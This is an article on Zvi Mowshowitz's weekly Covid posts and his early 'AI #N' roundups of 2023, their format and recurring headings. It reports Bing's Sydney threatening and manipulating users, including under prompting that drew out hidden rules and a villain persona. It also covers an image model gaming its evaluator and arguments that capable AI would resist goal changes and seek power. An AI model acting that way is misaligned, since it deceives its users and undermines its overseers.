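# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly "AI #N" roundups in 2023: origins and format

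## The weekly Covid-19 posts and how they ended, 2020 to February 2023

Since February 2023 the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz has published a weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He numbers the issues "AI #1", "AI #2" and so on, and number 197 came out on 3 December 2026. In each issue he collects the week's news, papers and arguments under headings and adds his comments. For most of the three years before AI #1, he had written a similar weekly post about Covid-19, and that series was just ending when the first AI issue appeared.

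Mowshowitz has a degree in mathematics from Columbia University and first became known as a professional player of *Magic: The Gathering*, a trading-card game. He won Pro Tour Tokyo in 2001 and entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. He has also worked as a trader, including at Jane Street Capital, and ran MetaMed, a company that analysed medical research and closed in 2015. His blog appears on Substack and WordPress, and he cross-posts it under the name Zvi to LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI risk.

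### From occasional posts to a weekly one

The first post in his Covid series on LessWrong dates from 2 March 2020. The second followed on 13 March, the day the United States declared a national emergency, and dealt mostly with what schools do besides teaching, such as feeding and supervising children. His 17 March post was more personal. He regretted not having sold his investments and admitted that he had not expected the pandemic to get so bad. A post of 1 April discussed how much the dose of virus matters. A reader who later went through these early posts to test the belief that LessWrong had called the pandemic early found that they started too late and made no predictions, which seems fair for March 2020.

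The forecasting habit appeared within weeks, though. On 31 May, in *Covid-19: My Current Model*, Zvi (2020) set out his beliefs about the disease at length and reviewed a list of predictions by the blogger Scott Alexander. He treated Alexander's percentages as prices and said whether he would buy, sell or hold each one. Alexander had given a 20% chance to a scientific consensus that the drug hydroxychloroquine was significantly effective. Mowshowitz had already lowered that to 15% and now lowered it to 10%. When a reader in the comments was more optimistic about the drug, Mowshowitz bet $30 against the reader's $10, to be settled by Alexander's eventual verdict, and won.

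The posts became weekly at about the same time. Zvi posted updates on 14 and 29 May, then on two consecutive Thursdays, 4 and 11 June. His tables ran from Thursday to Wednesday, so each post could cover a full week that had ended the day before. *Covid-19 6/4* (Zvi, 2020) already had a section called "The Numbers", with positive tests and deaths for five US regions and test positivity for New York and the nation. For the week to 3 June, he counted 46,848 positive tests in the South and 8,947 in New York, where the share of tests that were positive had fallen to 2.2%.

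Most of the rest of that post was speculation, as he acknowledged. Crowds were protesting in many cities after the murder of George Floyd, and he expected a surge of infections. He told readers they could check this by watching New York, which had plentiful testing and a clear downward trend. If New York kept improving for two more weeks, he reasoned, the protests themselves had not done much to spread the virus. One commenter called the prediction extremely overconfident and answered with a set of counter-predictions, each at 75% or more. Zvi replied that he had come across as surer than he was. Another commenter asked for graphs in place of tables. By June 2021 the posts had charts, and he was wondering whether to trim them because falling case numbers had made the recent end of the curves hard to read.

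### What readers used them for, and LessWrong's front page

For many readers, the posts replaced the news. When the series ended, one reader wrote that the posts had been practically their only news source for most of the run, because ordinary reporting took too much effort to decode. Another doubted they could have navigated the past three years as well without the posts. Readers also asked Mowshowitz to evaluate things for them. In June 2021, so many were asking about one podcaster's Covid theories that he wrote a section begging them to stop and quoted $500 an hour to look into the matter further.

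Readers also corrected and challenged him. In the same post, he had put the Delta variant at 40% more contagious than its predecessor. A reader noticed that this seemed low compared with British experts' estimates, and Mowshowitz found that he had started with 40%, moved to about 60% in later calculations and forgotten to go back and change the earlier figure. He corrected the text. That September, one Australian reader called his description of the country's lockdowns as house arrest "hyperbolic nonsense", while another mostly agreed with him.

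Mowshowitz wrote for his own blog, and the copies cross-posted to LessWrong had formatting that was awkward to edit, so the forum's moderators agreed to make corrections there for him. Tone was a larger problem. LessWrong separates front-page posts from "personal blog" entries, and the update of 4 June 2020 carried the personal label. The moderators did recommend the long post of 31 May. The moderator responsible called it the best summary of the past month or so, but added that the site should not become all about Covid. Some readers disliked the choice. One complained that Mowshowitz had stated his conclusions without the data behind them, so the post would persuade only people who already trusted him. Another was troubled that a recommended post called most governments "lying liars". The writer Rob Bensinger replied to the first complaint that this was Mowshowitz's seventeenth Covid post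 on the site and that he had shown his work in the earlier ones.

As cases rose before the 2020 holidays, a moderator went further and made an exception to the front-page guidelines for that week's update and those of the coming weeks. The exception applied only to these updates, not to other Covid content, and would last until case counts fell substantially or the moderators changed their minds. Mowshowitz replied that he wrote the posts for his own blog and, given the topics, could not have met the forum's norms even if he had wanted to. One reader worried that front-page placement now gave full standing to a stream of Twitter links and political jabs, and would have preferred a separate post with only the critical information. Another offered to edit each update for tone, though this would have delayed information that readers wanted quickly by perhaps 12 to 24 hours. Mowshowitz invited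 that reader to send a sample.

### The layout of a late Covid post

The layout was settled long before February 2023. The post of Thursday 16 February, the second to last in the series, opens with a few informal paragraphs, followed by an executive summary. In busy weeks, readers could read the summary instead of the whole post. In early January 2022, at the height of the Omicron wave, the summary had three points: record case numbers would probably continue for a few weeks, hospitals were under pressure but holding, and anyone who fell ill should try to get a negative test before ending isolation, whatever the official guidance.

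"The Numbers" came next, usually introduced with "Let's run the numbers." He repeated the previous week's forecast of American cases and deaths, gave the result beneath it, and made a new forecast for the week ahead. On 16 February he predicted 210,000 cases and 2,625 deaths, and on 23 February he reported 210,000 cases and 2,396 deaths.

| Post | Cases forecast | Cases reported | Deaths forecast | Deaths reported |
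|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021, after Labor Day | 1.1 million | 940,000 | 11,150 | 10,272 |
| Early January 2022 | 3.5 million | 3.57 million | 10,800 | 8,814 |
| 16 February 2023 | 220,000 | 225,000 | 2,750 | 2,823 |
| 23 February 2023 | 210,000 | 210,000 | 2,625 | 2,396 |

Scoring his forecasts was useful mainly when he was wrong. In January 2022 he called his case forecast a random bullseye and his death forecast a big miss. He had expected deaths to jump, and the best explanation he could find for why they hadn't was that the milder Omicron variant had taken over sooner than he thought, so he lowered his expectations for the following weeks. He also repeatedly forgot that holidays delay reporting. He overlooked Labor Day in 2021, noting that it was not the first time he had made this mistake, and Presidents Day in the final week.

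He also adjusted the count against which he scored his case forecast for that final week, which is partly why the forecast was exactly right. Arizona had reported 23,000 cases, which he took for a backlog, and he cut the figure to 4,000. Without the cut, the national total would have been about 229,000. The correction was sensible, and he described it openly.

Themed sections followed the numbers and changed from week to week. In the main one on 16 February, Mowshowitz criticized a study of Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral drug, that the cardiologist Eric Topol had shared. He objected that the difference between treated and untreated patients mostly began on day zero, while patients by default received the drug on day one, so the drug could hardly have caused it. The study didn't change his view of Paxlovid, but it lowered his opinion of peer review. A section called "In Other Covid News" contained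 short items, including the closing of the Johns Hopkins tracker, whose data he had previously used to check his own. "Other Medical and Research News" covered drug pricing, womb transplants, the YouTuber MrBeast's payments for eye surgery, and the size of American restaurant portions.

By then, much of a typical Covid post had little to do with Covid. AI had also been appearing in the posts for some time. In the comments on the June 2021 issue, readers argue about the chances of an AI catastrophe, responding to a passage that sorted views on the question into camps.

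### Twitter lists and open tabs

Mowshowitz explained how he gathered all this in *How To Best Use Twitter*, a post from early in the war in Ukraine. He knew of no practical way other than Twitter to follow a pandemic or a war as it happened. He found television nearly useless for domestic events, and thought Bloomberg was the only written outlet that kept up, on the markets. He also found Twitter's own feed unsuitable because an algorithm chose what to show, so he couldn't rely on seeing what he wanted or tell when he had reached the end of the new posts.

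Mowshowitz kept separate lists for politics, economics, *Magic* and other subjects in Tweetdeck, a free program that showed Twitter as parallel columns. He read one subject at a time to avoid the effort of switching. He thought a list worked best with 20 to 100 accounts, and he chose whom to add by looking back over a person's posts and judging their average quality. He kept the Covid list small, limiting it to people he wanted to check for Covid and did not want to keep following after the pandemic.

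In *How To Best Use Twitter*, Mowshowitz conceded that he checked the site more than would be healthy for most people, and that keeping up with Covid had required it. Over the week he collected links, quotations and charts, then sorted them under headings and wrote a comment on each, from a single line to several paragraphs. He kept using Twitter lists after the pandemic. In a later post, *twitter thoughts for you*, he wrote that he no longer looked at the feed of accounts he followed at all, and that he put anyone whose posts he wanted to see on a list.

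### The handover

Mowshowitz opened the 16 February post with AI. He wrote that he had a lot of browser tabs open from that day, all about Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was behaving in hostile and manipulative ways. He had "half-joked" that he would have to switch to weekly AI posts, and everyone who replied took the idea seriously and liked it. He called Covid boring by comparison, "which is great". In the comments, one reader asked where the AI news was and how many of the incremental advances really mattered.

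AI #1 followed within days, with the Bing episode as its main subject. On 23 February Mowshowitz ended the weekly Covid posts. He recalled a judge at old *Magic* tournaments who used to tell players that an opponent who fails to show up is the best possible situation, and said that he had hoped every week to find nothing left to report and now had. He also said he needed to look into the possibility of AI destroying all value in the universe, which was not his first choice of a new subject. Falling numbers had made weekly Covid reports unnecessary for a while, so he seems to have stopped when he did because he thought AI needed weekly coverage.

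Mowshowitz planned to stop looking for Covid information and checking the Covid list. He would still keep what he came across if it met a much higher bar, and write a separate post if something deserved one. Under "Predictions for Next Week", he wrote that he would make no more formal predictions.

Most of the comments were thanks, including some from people who had already stopped reading because the subject no longer mattered enough to them. One grateful reader asked him to continue with some kind of weekly post, because a week was short enough to keep in touch and long enough not to burden reader or writer. Another thought such a series might be somewhat valuable, but that Mowshowitz's talents would be significantly better applied elsewhere. The objection is serious, since a weekly survey takes hours that could go into longer work on a single question. Mowshowitz had already published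 AI #1, so in practice he had chosen to keep writing weekly.

Mowshowitz could carry much of his Covid routine over to AI almost unchanged. Thursday remained a publication day, and issue 197 came out on one. His lists needed new members, but he could compile them the same way. "In Other Covid News" needed only the word "Covid" replaced. His habit of pairing a link with a blunt comment suited AI papers as well as it had suited medical ones.

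"The Numbers" had no such successor. For Covid, he had two figures every week from official sources, in the same units each time, so anyone could see within seven days how far off his predictions had been. AI had no comparable weekly count. He could still put probabilities on events, as he had done with Alexander's list in May 2020, but most such questions take months or years to resolve. He had also used the Covid figures to judge when he could stop, and he had no equivalent measure for AI.

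## The first five issues, February and March 2023

Mowshowitz published his first AI roundup on Tuesday 21 February 2023, two days before his last weekly Covid post, and the fifth on 30 March. Over those five weeks he worked out an order of subjects that began with current products, then moved to existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control of its future) and ended with jokes. He also revived the executive summary from the Covid posts, then dropped it.

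### The Sydney episode

Microsoft had announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, early that month. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, described it as a search interface with a chatbot that could run searches, summarize the results and write poems and jokes. The chatbot's internal name was Sydney, and it could turn hostile. Marvin von Hagen, who had posted its hidden rules on Twitter, reported on 14 February that it had called him a potential threat and written, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When another user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and wrote, "You have not been a good user." In a long conversation, it declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and kept insisting that the reporter's marriage was unhappy. Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day, and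 restricted what the chatbot could write about itself. Within about two weeks, Microsoft began to relax the limits, first to six messages per conversation and sixty per day.

Users put effort into getting some of the strangest transcripts from Sydney. The newsletter Stratechery (2023) describes how its writer copied other people's prompts without success, then got results by following up on von Hagen's tweet. He eventually drew out a villain called Venom by asking Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Bloomberg then reported that Sydney had described itself as having a split personality, without mentioning how much prompting this had taken.

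### AI #1: one subject and a small roundup

Zvi opened *AI #1* with a picture of his open Bing tabs and called it an attempt at a roundup of Sydney and the past week's AI events, though most of the post is about the Bing chatbot. The contents list in the WordPress copy has 20 main headings. The first four cover the chatbot's behaviour, Microsoft's response and the likely causes. The next several cover what the new Bing was good for, whether users could make it produce racist statements, share prices and jobs. Number 15, "In Other AI News This Week", lists only an American declaration on the military use of AI and a trick that strong human players had used to beat KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go.

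For the causes, Mowshowitz relied on a very long comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, which he quoted in full. OpenAI had trained its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they like. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped this step, because ChatGPT had been out for only two and a half months and OpenAI had spent years building the method and the data. Briefly training an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, on sample dialogues would have been much quicker.

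A model like that tends to continue whatever kind of conversation it is in, so a quarrel gets steadily worse. Bing could also search the web, so news reports of its outbursts could end up in the text it was responding to. Mowshowitz thought this explanation was probably right, and Gwern later added a note that the guess about GPT-4 had been correct.

Mowshowitz had not yet been able to try the new Bing. Based on others' reports, he expected chat to be the future of search. He didn't much mind the chatbot's tantrums, since a user could restart the conversation, but he worried more about invented facts. One test had found inaccurate information in 7 of 15 answers about recent news.

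Number 16 is a primer called "Basics of AI Wiping Out All Value in the Universe, Take 1". Zvi argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities that match or exceed a human's, is possible, might come soon and could have any goal. He said a sufficiently capable system would pursue almost any goal more effectively if it preserved itself, stopped people from changing the goal, and gained resources and power. He concluded that such a system would by default kill everyone, and that humanity would get no second try. He mostly stated these steps without defending them, admitting that he lacked the space and skill for a full justification, and linked to longer explanations by other people.

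In the next section, "Bad Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism Takes Ho!", Mowshowitz criticized other people's arguments. "Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism", which became "NotKillEveryoneism" in the following issue, was his half-joking name for the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. He thought "AI safety" had come to mean preventing chatbots from making racist remarks. He called Elon Musk's decision to help create OpenAI the worst take of all, because it had started a race with Google. The last two sections were about what to do, and he twice asked readers not to focus on that part. His main advice was to avoid making things worse, above all by not working on more capable AI.

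### The limits he set

Before any of this, Mowshowitz listed nine "points of order". He wanted people new to LessWrong and its ideas to be able to follow the post. He called himself "an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else", and warned that experts would correct some of what he wrote. He would leave out most things that had not come to light in the past week, almost everything technical, and speculation about future paths to AGI. He would cover bad arguments about safety, but helpful proposals only if they were directly linked to the week's events.

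The warning about corrections was justified at once. Mowshowitz had described one user's request to the chatbot as a translation from Russian, and a LessWrong reader pointed out that the language was Ukrainian. The Substack text includes the correction, but the WordPress copy does not. He explained on LessWrong that he was editing the post as late feedback came in and that the newest version was on Substack. In the section on share prices, the Substack text still gives Microsoft's fall from $272 to $258 as 4%, when it is just over 5%.

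One reader on Substack doubted that the post would reach newcomers. The reader compared it with Katelyn Jetelina's pandemic newsletter, *Your Local Epidemiologist*, which often gave up detail for readability. The reader thought Jetelina had changed some minds that way, but that sharing Mowshowitz's essays with friends outside the field would only hurt the sharer's credibility. The criticism seems fair for AI #1, because although Mowshowitz explained his terms, a newcomer had to read a great deal about one chatbot before reaching the primer.

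### Dates and layout, AI #1 to AI #5

| Issue | Date in 2023 | Days since previous issue | Numbered sections | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI #1: Sydney and Bing | Tuesday 21 February | – | 20 | Points of order, then examples of Sydney's behaviour |
| AI #2 | Thursday 2 March | 9 | 22 | Executive summary, then markets |
| AI #3 | Thursday 9 March | 7 | 26 | Executive summary, then markets |
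| AI #4: Introducing GPT-4 | Tuesday 21 March | 12 | 33 | Executive summary, then GPT-4 |
| AI #5: Level One Bard | Thursday 30 March | 9 | 31 | Short opening and reading recommendations |

Only one of the four gaps between the first five issues was exactly a week. The last Covid post came out on the Thursday after AI #1, which may be why the AI series didn't move to Thursdays until its second issue.

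By *AI #2*, Zvi was covering news soon after it broke. He put OpenAI's new interface for ChatGPT at the top of the summary. It let other companies build the model into their own products, at a price 90% lower than before. Posts collected by Christian (2023) show that OpenAI had released it the day before, on 1 March.

The main addition in AI #2 was an executive summary. It listed four top updates with their section numbers and gave Mowshowitz's opinion of them in a few paragraphs. He then explained the order of the post. Sections 2 to 9 covered short-term developments, sections 10 to 20 covered longer-term questions and the danger of losing everything, and the last two held other news and jokes. The section on Sydney moved down to third, after the summary and a section on markets.

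Mowshowitz also changed how he presented the debate about AI risk after the economist Robin Hanson complained that AI #1 seemed to divide people into reasonable ones who worried about AI and unworried ones with bad arguments. Mowshowitz called the complaint very reasonable. In AI #2 he wrote that informed people could defend almost any position except near-certainty that all would be well, and he named the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as someone who expected things to turn out fine. He still gave bad arguments their own section, which continued to include the publicly stated views of the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft.

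In *AI #3*, Zvi wrote, "The overall structure is getting settled." The contents and summary came first, followed by present-day developments in sections 2 to 17, existential risk in sections 18 to 25, and jokes in section 26. Zvi had moved other news from near the end to the first half.

Mowshowitz admitted that the boundary between the two main parts was fuzzy. The hardest case was the Waluigi Effect, the idea that training a chatbot to play a well-behaved character can make the opposite character easier to bring out. He considered it the most important item of the week because it helped explain Sydney and might matter for far more powerful systems. He put it in section 17, the last before the part on existential risk. Fake videos and automated scams were also hard to place. They were in the part on long-term danger in AI #2, but by AI #5 they had moved to the end of the part on present-day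 capabilities, where they fit better.

Mowshowitz opened AI #3 with "Welcome to week three of the AI era" and said he was leaving that day for a four-day holiday in Mexico, during which he would not write. He joked that the pace of events would surely slow down soon. OpenAI announced GPT-4 the following Tuesday, 14 March (dated from the comments under Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4*, 2023). The holiday and the size of the GPT-4 news probably account for most of the twelve-day gap before the next issue. He opened that issue, also published on a Tuesday, with "Lemon, it's Tuesday", adapting a joke from the sitcom *30 Rock* about a week that already feels too long.

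In *AI #4*, Zvi put GPT-4 first after the executive summary. This mainly displaced the section on markets, since a new model belonged among the present-day developments anyway. He quoted OpenAI's announcement at length and commented as he went. *AI #4* kept the executive summary and had a more useful contents list, with a one-line description beside each heading. The list in *AI #2* had only headings, many of them jokes that gave a new reader little idea of the subject.

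An hour after Zvi posted *AI #4*, Google opened the waiting list for Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, and the next issue took its title from Bard. In *AI #5*, he dropped the long executive summary but kept the one-line section descriptions, only some of which were informative. The one for bad arguments about AI risk was "They never stop." Below the list, he recommended particular sections and then, as before, said which ranges of sections covered which topics. Sections 2 to 23 were mostly about capabilities.

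In AI #5, Mowshowitz recommended the sections on Bard, everyday uses, other news, fake videos and jokes, along with a separate post on plug-ins for GPT. He recommended none of sections 24 to 30, which included most of the material on existential risk. This is surprising, since he had taken up AI partly because of that risk. He may have assumed that readers who cared about it would read those sections anyway, or that most people wanted the practical news.

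### How far the limits held

Mowshowitz mostly kept to his limit of covering the past week. When he included something older, he usually gave its date, as with a February article in AI #3 that he said he had missed the week before. But "the past week" meant the time since the previous issue, which for AI #4 was nearly two weeks.

Mowshowitz remained an amateur in the sense he had meant, but he didn't need to know machine learning to question some of the research he covered. In AI #3 he discussed an experiment in which 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, half of them with access to ChatGPT. Access cut the time taken by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4, both large effects. He asked why only 33% of the group with access were using ChatGPT at work two weeks later. One possible explanation he gave was that the judges had rewarded generic answers, while much of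 a real job requires something more specific.

He applied his rule on technical material less strictly. He made one large exception in AI #1, where much of Gwern's comment is about training methods. He followed the rule in AI #3, giving a new class of image model from OpenAI a single sentence. This was harder in AI #4 because the most important news that week, GPT-4, was technical. He went through OpenAI's claims about stable training, exam results and fewer invented facts. He often took the user's side. For example, he looked forward to setting the model's tone and style through instructions, and regretted OpenAI's restrictions on this.

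Mowshowitz had promised in February to help first-time readers, and he kept trying to write for them, with mixed results. He tried to make the Waluigi Effect section of AI #3 shorter and more accessible than the post it was based on, and AI #5 had a section of possible explanations of AI risk for "Normies". But in AI #3 he quoted a safety researcher who would let Sydney "paperclip me", and he didn't explain that this referred to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Newcomers could easily have missed the reference, which regular readers of LessWrong would have recognized.

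Mowshowitz excluded helpful proposals from only the first issue. In AI #1, he refused to share his ideas for reducing invented facts because they would speed up AI if they worked, and there was no point in sharing them if they didn't. Nine days later, AI #2 had a section called "Things That Could Possibly Help?". He wrote that he was still hesitant, then asked whether companies had tried rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" and punishing it severely for making things up. AI #3 included a proposal from the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had asked Microsoft to stop Sydney from claiming to be conscious. Microsoft had acted on it within hours.

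By the fifth issue, "Reasonable AI NotKillEveryoneism Takes" was a regular part of the roundup, and Mowshowitz described it as happily expanding. Readers also made proposals. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI #4* argued for training models on human preferences from the start, so that developers would align a system before making it capable. In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz reported on a program that used GPT-4 to set itself tasks and carry them out. He thought giving AI agency and motives of its own was the worst thing a new AI company could work on.

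## The recurring headings and what each one holds

*AI #13*, from 25 May 2023, shows the roundup in a settled form. Its contents list has 32 entries, and the first two are the introduction and the list itself. Mowshowitz had already used about half of the other thirty headings in some form. The rest were specific to that week, such as "AI Comes to Windows 11". Seven weeks earlier, in *AI #6*, he had explained that there were so many sections because he liked to give an item its own section, however short, if he thought it worth noticing by itself.

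AI #6 still had a short executive summary, which listed the ranges of sections that covered capabilities, danger and jokes. AI #13 had a four-paragraph introduction instead, with no ranges. Its subjects followed roughly the order Mowshowitz had settled on in March, but readers had to find where each one began and ended.

### Mundane utility and its opposite

"Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" follows the introduction and contents. A language model is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which writes by predicting the next word. "Mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's phrase for the everyday usefulness of AI, as opposed to its largest promises and dangers. In AI #13, the section includes the company Ramp's claim that it could save businesses 3% on expenses by having AI check receipts and compare prices. The software writer Patrick McKenzie suggested that people who are bad at searching Google gain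 most from asking an AI. Mowshowitz had similarly noticed in his own work that the less he knew about a subject, the more an AI helped him compared with Google.

The word "mundane" also reflects a distinction he needed for his argument about risk. Later in the same issue, he responded to the writer Nabeel Qureshi's warning that banning AI would mean giving up tutors for every child and free medical advice for the poor. Mowshowitz said that almost nobody wanted to ban current systems or new uses for them, and that the proposals were to stop developing more capable ones. He could therefore be enthusiastic about the products in the first section and alarmed by the research in later ones without contradicting himself.

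"Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", in use by April 2023, covers failures and disappointments. The section is tiny in *AI #13*. The columnist Scott Lincicome complained that AI kept suggesting exclamatory replies to his work emails, and Mowshowitz added that whenever he asked for something the length of a tweet, he got drivel and hashtags. Mowshowitz didn't use this heading every week. *AI #11*, two weeks earlier, had the positive section but not this one.

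The heading "Fun With Image, Sound and Video Generation" covers pictures, voices and films. One item in AI #13 was more serious than the heading suggests. Researchers had trained an image model with rewards for showing the requested number of animals, and it learned to write the number on the picture. Mowshowitz loved this as a clean example of a system manipulating the person who evaluates it, one of the main things he feared from more capable AI.

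### Deepfakes and jobs

Zvi used the heading "Botpocalypse Soon?" in AI #1, and by the third issue it was "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon". A deepfake is a realistic imitation of a person or event made with AI, and "botpocalypse" combines "bot" and "apocalypse". He could adjust the wording to fit the news, as in AI #13, which has a separate "Deepfaketown Right Now" for fakes that had already had consequences.

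That Monday, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. According to a market newsletter he quoted, the S&P 500 share index fell 30 points in minutes and recovered once people learned that the picture was fake. Mowshowitz called this close to an ideal warning, because the losses should have been limited to people who traded badly on the false news. He also reported that a fraudster in China imitated a man's friend by voice and video and obtained about $600,000. The victim told the bank quickly and recovered about 81% of the money.

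In the usual section that follows, Mowshowitz disagreed with Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI and had placed scams, influence operations and proof of identity among the harder problems in AI policy. Mowshowitz thought they were clearly among the easier ones. He argued that crude tricks worked for now because people did not expect them, and would work less well as people learned, though he remained worried about the elderly. Someone could check a caller's identity with an agreed phrase or a question that a stranger couldn't answer. Society could also tolerate mistakes with fakes, whereas he believed it had to control a superhuman AI at the first attempt.

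Zvi had taken the same position in AI #3, working from a *Washington Post* report of about 36,000 impersonation scams in the United States in a year. That was roughly one for every 10,000 people, and he thought even ten times as many would be mostly fine. By May the evidence included a much larger theft and a brief fall in the stock market. He expected things to get trickier for a while, but his confidence in the defences hadn't changed much. Both discussions appear under the same heading, so a reader can easily compare them.

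The heading "They Took Our Jobs" names a complaint that Mowshowitz mostly did not share. In AI #3 he discussed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that AI cannot cause unemployment, because regulation keeps it out of most of the economy and the regulated part keeps growing. He thought this was exaggerated. His simpler reason for optimism was that employers had many jobs they would fill if they could find good workers at the right price, and that a society made richer by automation could pay for more of those jobs.

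In AI #13, Mowshowitz disagreed with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was more optimistic about jobs. Asked whether AI would take 90% of jobs within 20 years, Caplan had said he would be surprised if it took 9%. Mowshowitz also expected new jobs to replace lost ones, but he could not see how AI would take so few of the existing ones. He thought Caplan had learned too little from a bet covered in AI #5. Caplan had bet that no AI would get As on five of his last six exams by January 2029, and AI #5 reported that GPT-4 earned an A about three months after he made the bet.

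### Products, news and speculation

"Introducing" lists new products, usually with a line or two on each. In AI #13 these included a search assistant from Perplexity, a language model trained on the dark web, and a service with more than 1,000 artificial voices. Mowshowitz found it funny that an enthusiast whose main product was an AI newsletter suggested using the Perplexity product to write one.

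He admitted that the same few applications seemed to return each week under different names, and that he had no time to find out which were good. The section is therefore useful for finding products but a poor guide to whether to try them. He had better evidence in AI #11, which included a ranking of models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. GPT-4 led with 1,274, while the older GPT-3.5 had 1,155.

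"In Other AI News" covers events that do not need their own section. In AI #13, the first item was a $450 million investment in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Mowshowitz wondered why the sum wasn't larger. He also thought the company's Twitter announcement did not sound like it came from a company that put safety first, though he found the official version a little better.

In AI #4, Zvi put news items and other people's predictions together under "In Other News and AI Speculation". He separated them in AI #6, where "Quiet Speculations" is "a grab bag of other suggestions and theories." This should help readers tell events from guesses, although AI #13 still includes an optimistic case for Amazon's advertising business under news.

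The speculations range from jokes to discussions of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether there had really been no major breakthrough in two weeks, and a researcher known as Davidad predicted that "the current AI winter will end in June," using a term that normally means years of little progress. Mowshowitz agreed that things seemed slow.

Another item was an optical illusion with a ring of pink dots. Anyone who stares at the cross in the middle eventually sees a moving green dot while the pink ones vanish. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a superintelligent AI finding a similar flaw deeper in the brain and triggering it by talking. Mowshowitz thought this was plausible. He reasoned that evolution had left such flaws alone because they did no harm in ordinary life, but that an AI searching for new ones might find some that people had no defence against.

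Podcasts had their own heading by April. In AI #13 it is called "The Week in Podcasts", and the section includes a talk by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that several people had recommended and Mowshowitz had not yet heard.

### Better ways to explain the danger

"Rhetorical Innovation" collects attempts to explain why AI might kill everyone. In the introduction to AI #13, Mowshowitz wrote that people making this case were slowly learning which approaches worked on which audiences, while their opponents were improving more slowly. The first attempt he quoted compared artificial general intelligence with a ballpoint pen in the hands of John Wick, the film assassin, just after someone has killed his dog. Wick represents superhuman ability, and the dog represents the AI's reason to do harm, which is that it could use the atoms in people for something else.

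Most of the section is more serious. Davidad had listed 13 problems that people would have to solve for a superintelligence to be safe, in terms that few outsiders could follow. Someone called Simeon rewrote the list in ordinary language but gave up on the ninth, "Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligence value handshake". Mowshowitz explained that AI programs could read one another's code and change their own in ways they could prove to the others, so they could make reliable agreements about goals and resources. Humans could not do this, and the AIs might leave them out.

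He then tried to shorten the list of 13, because several entries seemed to be versions of one problem, that a more capable system will do things its overseers do not anticipate. He ended with five groups: developers must be able to give a system goals at all, they must choose good goals, people must avoid being outsmarted, competition makes caution difficult, and guarding against dangerous AI may itself require dangerous abilities. He was not sure that the shorter list was more useful, and suggested that readers might want both. The shorter list is surely easier for newcomers to remember, since it also replaces the jargon with plain words.

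The section also records a success for one of Yudkowsky's metaphors, which Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said had clarified his own worry. In the metaphor, a ten-year-old beginner doubts that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can win and wants to know exactly how he will do it. Everyone else can tell that Carlsen will win, even though the child cannot foresee his moves. Later in the issue, Mowshowitz applied the comparison to European regulation, saying he could predict that the European Union would pass some bad laws but not which ones.

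### The quest for sane regulation

In AI #11, "The Quest for Sane Regulation" is a single section. Two weeks later, the topic had enough material for two sections, "OpenAI Requests Sane Regulation" and "The Quest for Sane Regulation Otherwise".

The adjective fits Mowshowitz's general distrust of regulators. In AI #3, he accused the US Food and Drug Administration of sabotaging the response to Covid and argued that such agencies routinely do immense damage. In AI #13, he still thought opposing regulation was generally a very good rule, but he made an exception for AI because of the risk to everyone's life. He wanted rules aimed at training the largest models.

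OpenAI's leaders had just proposed something close to this. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and an international body to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Smaller models would be exempt. Mowshowitz quoted the short statement in full and thought it was about as good as such a document could reasonably be.

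He did notice that it left out one reason for building superintelligence. The authors said that the benefits would be enormous and that stopping it would be very hard, but not that they expected to manage it safely.

Many commentators suspected a "ladder pull", in which OpenAI would use regulation to keep smaller competitors from following it. Mowshowitz answered that rules which fell hardest on OpenAI and spared small companies would be an odd way to do that, though he conceded that regulations tend to favour established firms regardless of intent. Davidad proposed a threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in the history of any number in a system. He estimated that GPT-4 exceeded this threshold and GPT-3 did not.

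### People who are worried and people who are not

The headings for opinions about extinction changed most. Mowshowitz began with "Bad Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism Takes Ho!" in AI #1, and by AI #5 he had one section for reasonable takes and another for bad ones. AI #6 keeps both and adds "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". AI #11 has neither "takes" section, but it keeps the worried section and also has "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

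In the older headings, Mowshowitz judged arguments before presenting them, which was close to Robin Hanson's complaint about the first issue. The new headings describe what people believe. By AI #13 the second of them had become "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Us", which better fit someone like Qureshi, who thought some worry was justified.

Among the worried, AI #13 includes Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and wrote an essay on how AI systems might go rogue. It also includes Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister of Israel, who feared that AI's ability to manipulate people would be unlimited and compared it with his own ability to manipulate his dog.

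The section on the less worried is longer, because Mowshowitz argued with almost everyone in it. The economist Garett Jones asked why productive countries have not wiped out unproductive ones if more intelligent beings destroy less intelligent ones. Yudkowsky answered that the relative gap does not determine whether the weaker group survives. He said that cows survive because humans cannot yet build anything better at producing what cows produce, and that humans would be in danger once AI could easily build better replacements for them.

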